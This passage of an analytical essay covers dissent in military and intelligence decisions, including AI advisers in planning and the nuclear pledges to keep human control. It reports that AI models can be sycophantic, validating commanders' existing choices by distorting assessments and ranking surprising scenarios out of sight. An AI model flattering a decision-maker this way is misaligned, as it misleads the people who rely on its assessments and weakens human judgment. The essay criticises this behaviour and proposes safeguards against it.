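The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that assigned dissent has the benefits of sincere dissent. In experiments published in 2001, she and her colleagues compared groups with a sincere dissenter to groups where someone played devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter prompted more original thinking, even when the devil's advocate was known to hold the assigned view. Devil's advocates also tended to make people think of more reasons for the opinion they already held.

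These experiments measured how people thought, not whether they correctly predicted an enemy's behaviour. Assigned dissent can still be better than none. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of earlier experiments found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than unchallenged expert advice.

A leader also learns more from sincere dissent than from assigned dissent. If an officer objects to only one assessment in twenty, the objection itself is a reason to look again. An objection from an officer who always objects, or from a model instructed to oppose the leader, is informative only if it includes new facts. A model that gives everyone the same estimate would disagree with a leader only when the leader's view did not fit the evidence, but it is uncertain whether people would treat that disagreement as sincere.

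Even good objections may go unheeded. In the nuclear workshop run by Pogrebna and Paul, participants noted that a group finds it hard to reopen a provisional consensus, and that anyone who objects at that point suffers socially for it. The final round of the simulation added automatic warnings at points where bias could enter. Pogrebna and Paul do not report measuring whether the warnings improved decisions.

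### Arguments over military AI in 2026

On 9 June 2026 PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, called AI sycophancy a "severe threat" to the armed forces. It argued that models could validate choices commanders had already made by distorting assessments and ignoring alternatives (reported in Liu, 2026, *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*). Liu's report mentions no operation in which this had happened. But the newspaper has also called military adoption of AI "inevitable" and urged the army to move faster, in a commentary on the Iran war (summarised in Liu, *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*).

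*Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement* (Srivatsan, 2026) describes a loop in which planners build their assumptions into a system, the system returns those assumptions as analysis, and busy commanders accept whatever matches doctrine. Srivatsan, a retired Indian naval officer writing in the journal of the United Service Institution of India, argues that the system does generate surprising scenarios but ranks them so low that they end up in an annex. Srivatsan believes this is why American and Israeli planners underestimated Iran's willingness to close the Strait of Hormuz. The mechanism is plausible, but this explanation is hard to check because the war plans are secret, and human planners have often made the same mistake without AI.

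Srivatsan proposes better-designed AI, including independent models that start from different assumptions and runs in which a model argues against the commander's plan. However, moving every unlikely disaster out of the annex would give a leader who fears an attack a longer list of ways it might come. Each scenario needs a probability beside it, and the unlikely peaceful explanations need to move out of the annex too.

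The two retired American officers who proposed an AI "Chief Skeptic" in Small Wars Journal are more hopeful and call such a machine "incorruptible". A model has no promotion to lose, which is an advantage over the KGB officers who worked on RYAN. But training can make it agreeable, and a leader can switch off an irritating model more easily than dismiss a general.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that officers develop judgment by exercising it, so a generation that defers to AI may become unable to challenge it. They want military academies to practise contesting plans and to keep a way of working without AI. Both measures are sensible even if the loss of skill turns out to be small, because someone has to be able to recognise a bad assessment.

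### What the nuclear commitments cover

Some people want to keep AI out of nuclear decisions altogether, but governments have promised much less. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. They also called for prudence in developing military AI. The statement is not a treaty and includes no means of checking compliance. It doesn't mention early warning, intelligence assessments or advice, so a president could personally order a strike after a chatbot had confirmed a false fear without violating its wording.

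The US defence act passed the following month states that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. It also mentions validating communications from command authorities, but not assessing whether an attack is coming.

An earlier American policy, the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, went further. It committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to start or end nuclear use. Britain and France made a similar pledge that year. The word "informing" covers advice, but the policy requires only that a person take part and does not rule out using AI. An analyst who glanced at a model's assessment and forwarded it would arguably satisfy that requirement.

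A ban on AI advice would be hard to define because models can translate intercepts, sort satellite images and summarise cables long before anyone asks whether war is coming. National Defense University's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* makes the related point that systems which filter information also shape the options commanders see. A narrower rule could forbid any model from giving a leader an overall probability of nuclear attack. That would remove one source of false confirmation, but also an assessment that might have shown the evidence was weak.

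### Safeguards and the time they take

Labelling a report as AI-written takes seconds, but readers will stop noticing the label once most reports carry it. It would be more useful to label each report with what the model did, since a chatbot that corrected the grammar poses much less risk than one that identified a ship's cargo as nuclear parts.

Tracing claims takes longer. If a report makes 20 claims and each takes five minutes to compare with its source, checking them all takes 100 minutes. Checking only the four claims the decision depends on takes 20. Adding reviewers can also shorten the delay. According to Srivatsan, the American campaign in Iran had 42 suggested targets an hour, which would leave a single reviewer about 86 seconds for each. Four reviewers could spend five minutes on every target without slowing the campaign.

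Whether to wait for a check depends on how much harm the delay could do. Suppose a check would reliably expose a false alarm. At a 50% chance of attack, waiting makes sense if the delay would do less harm in a real attack than acting on a false alarm would. At a 90% chance, waiting makes sense only if the delay would do less than a ninth as much harm. Boarding a cargo ship an hour later usually does little harm. With missiles reportedly ten minutes away, tracing the report would take too long, so officers need to agree on the checks beforehand, as the Strategic Air Command did after its false alarms of 1980.

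Someone must also be required to answer the dissent. Srivatsan proposes that commanders state in advance what would prove their plan wrong, and that a designated officer certify that someone considered the objections. That certification could become routine. A stricter rule would require whoever recommends action to explain in writing why the contrary evidence does not change the recommendation.

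Probabilities make such an answer easier to judge. If the file supports 15% and the leader believes 70%, the leader's odds are about 13 times higher. The reply should point to evidence outside the file that is about 13 times as likely to appear if an attack is coming as if it is not. A call from an ambassador might be nearly that strong, but a general feeling that the enemy is dangerous would not be. Writing the reply might take half an hour, and a mobilisation that unfolds over days leaves time for that.

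Recording ignored warnings takes a few minutes per entry and could eventually show how much weight a dissenter's warnings deserve. Suppose an office warned of attack in three of the four weeks that preceded real attacks and in 20 of 500 peaceful weeks. Its warning would have a likelihood ratio of about 19, enough to raise the estimated chance of an attack from 1% to 16%. To allow this calculation, the record must also include weeks without a warning and warnings that leaders heeded, and the warnings must use consistent vocabulary. Hanauer and Connell note that Israeli sentries and analysts worded their concerns very differently, whereas American intelligence ties phrases such as "very likely" to percentages.

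The record should include ignored reassurances, because an adviser who correctly said that no attack was coming deserves as much credit as one who foresaw an attack. Correct reassurances are easier to forget because no attack follows. If inquiries use the record only to punish people who missed an attack, advisers will protect themselves by warning more often.
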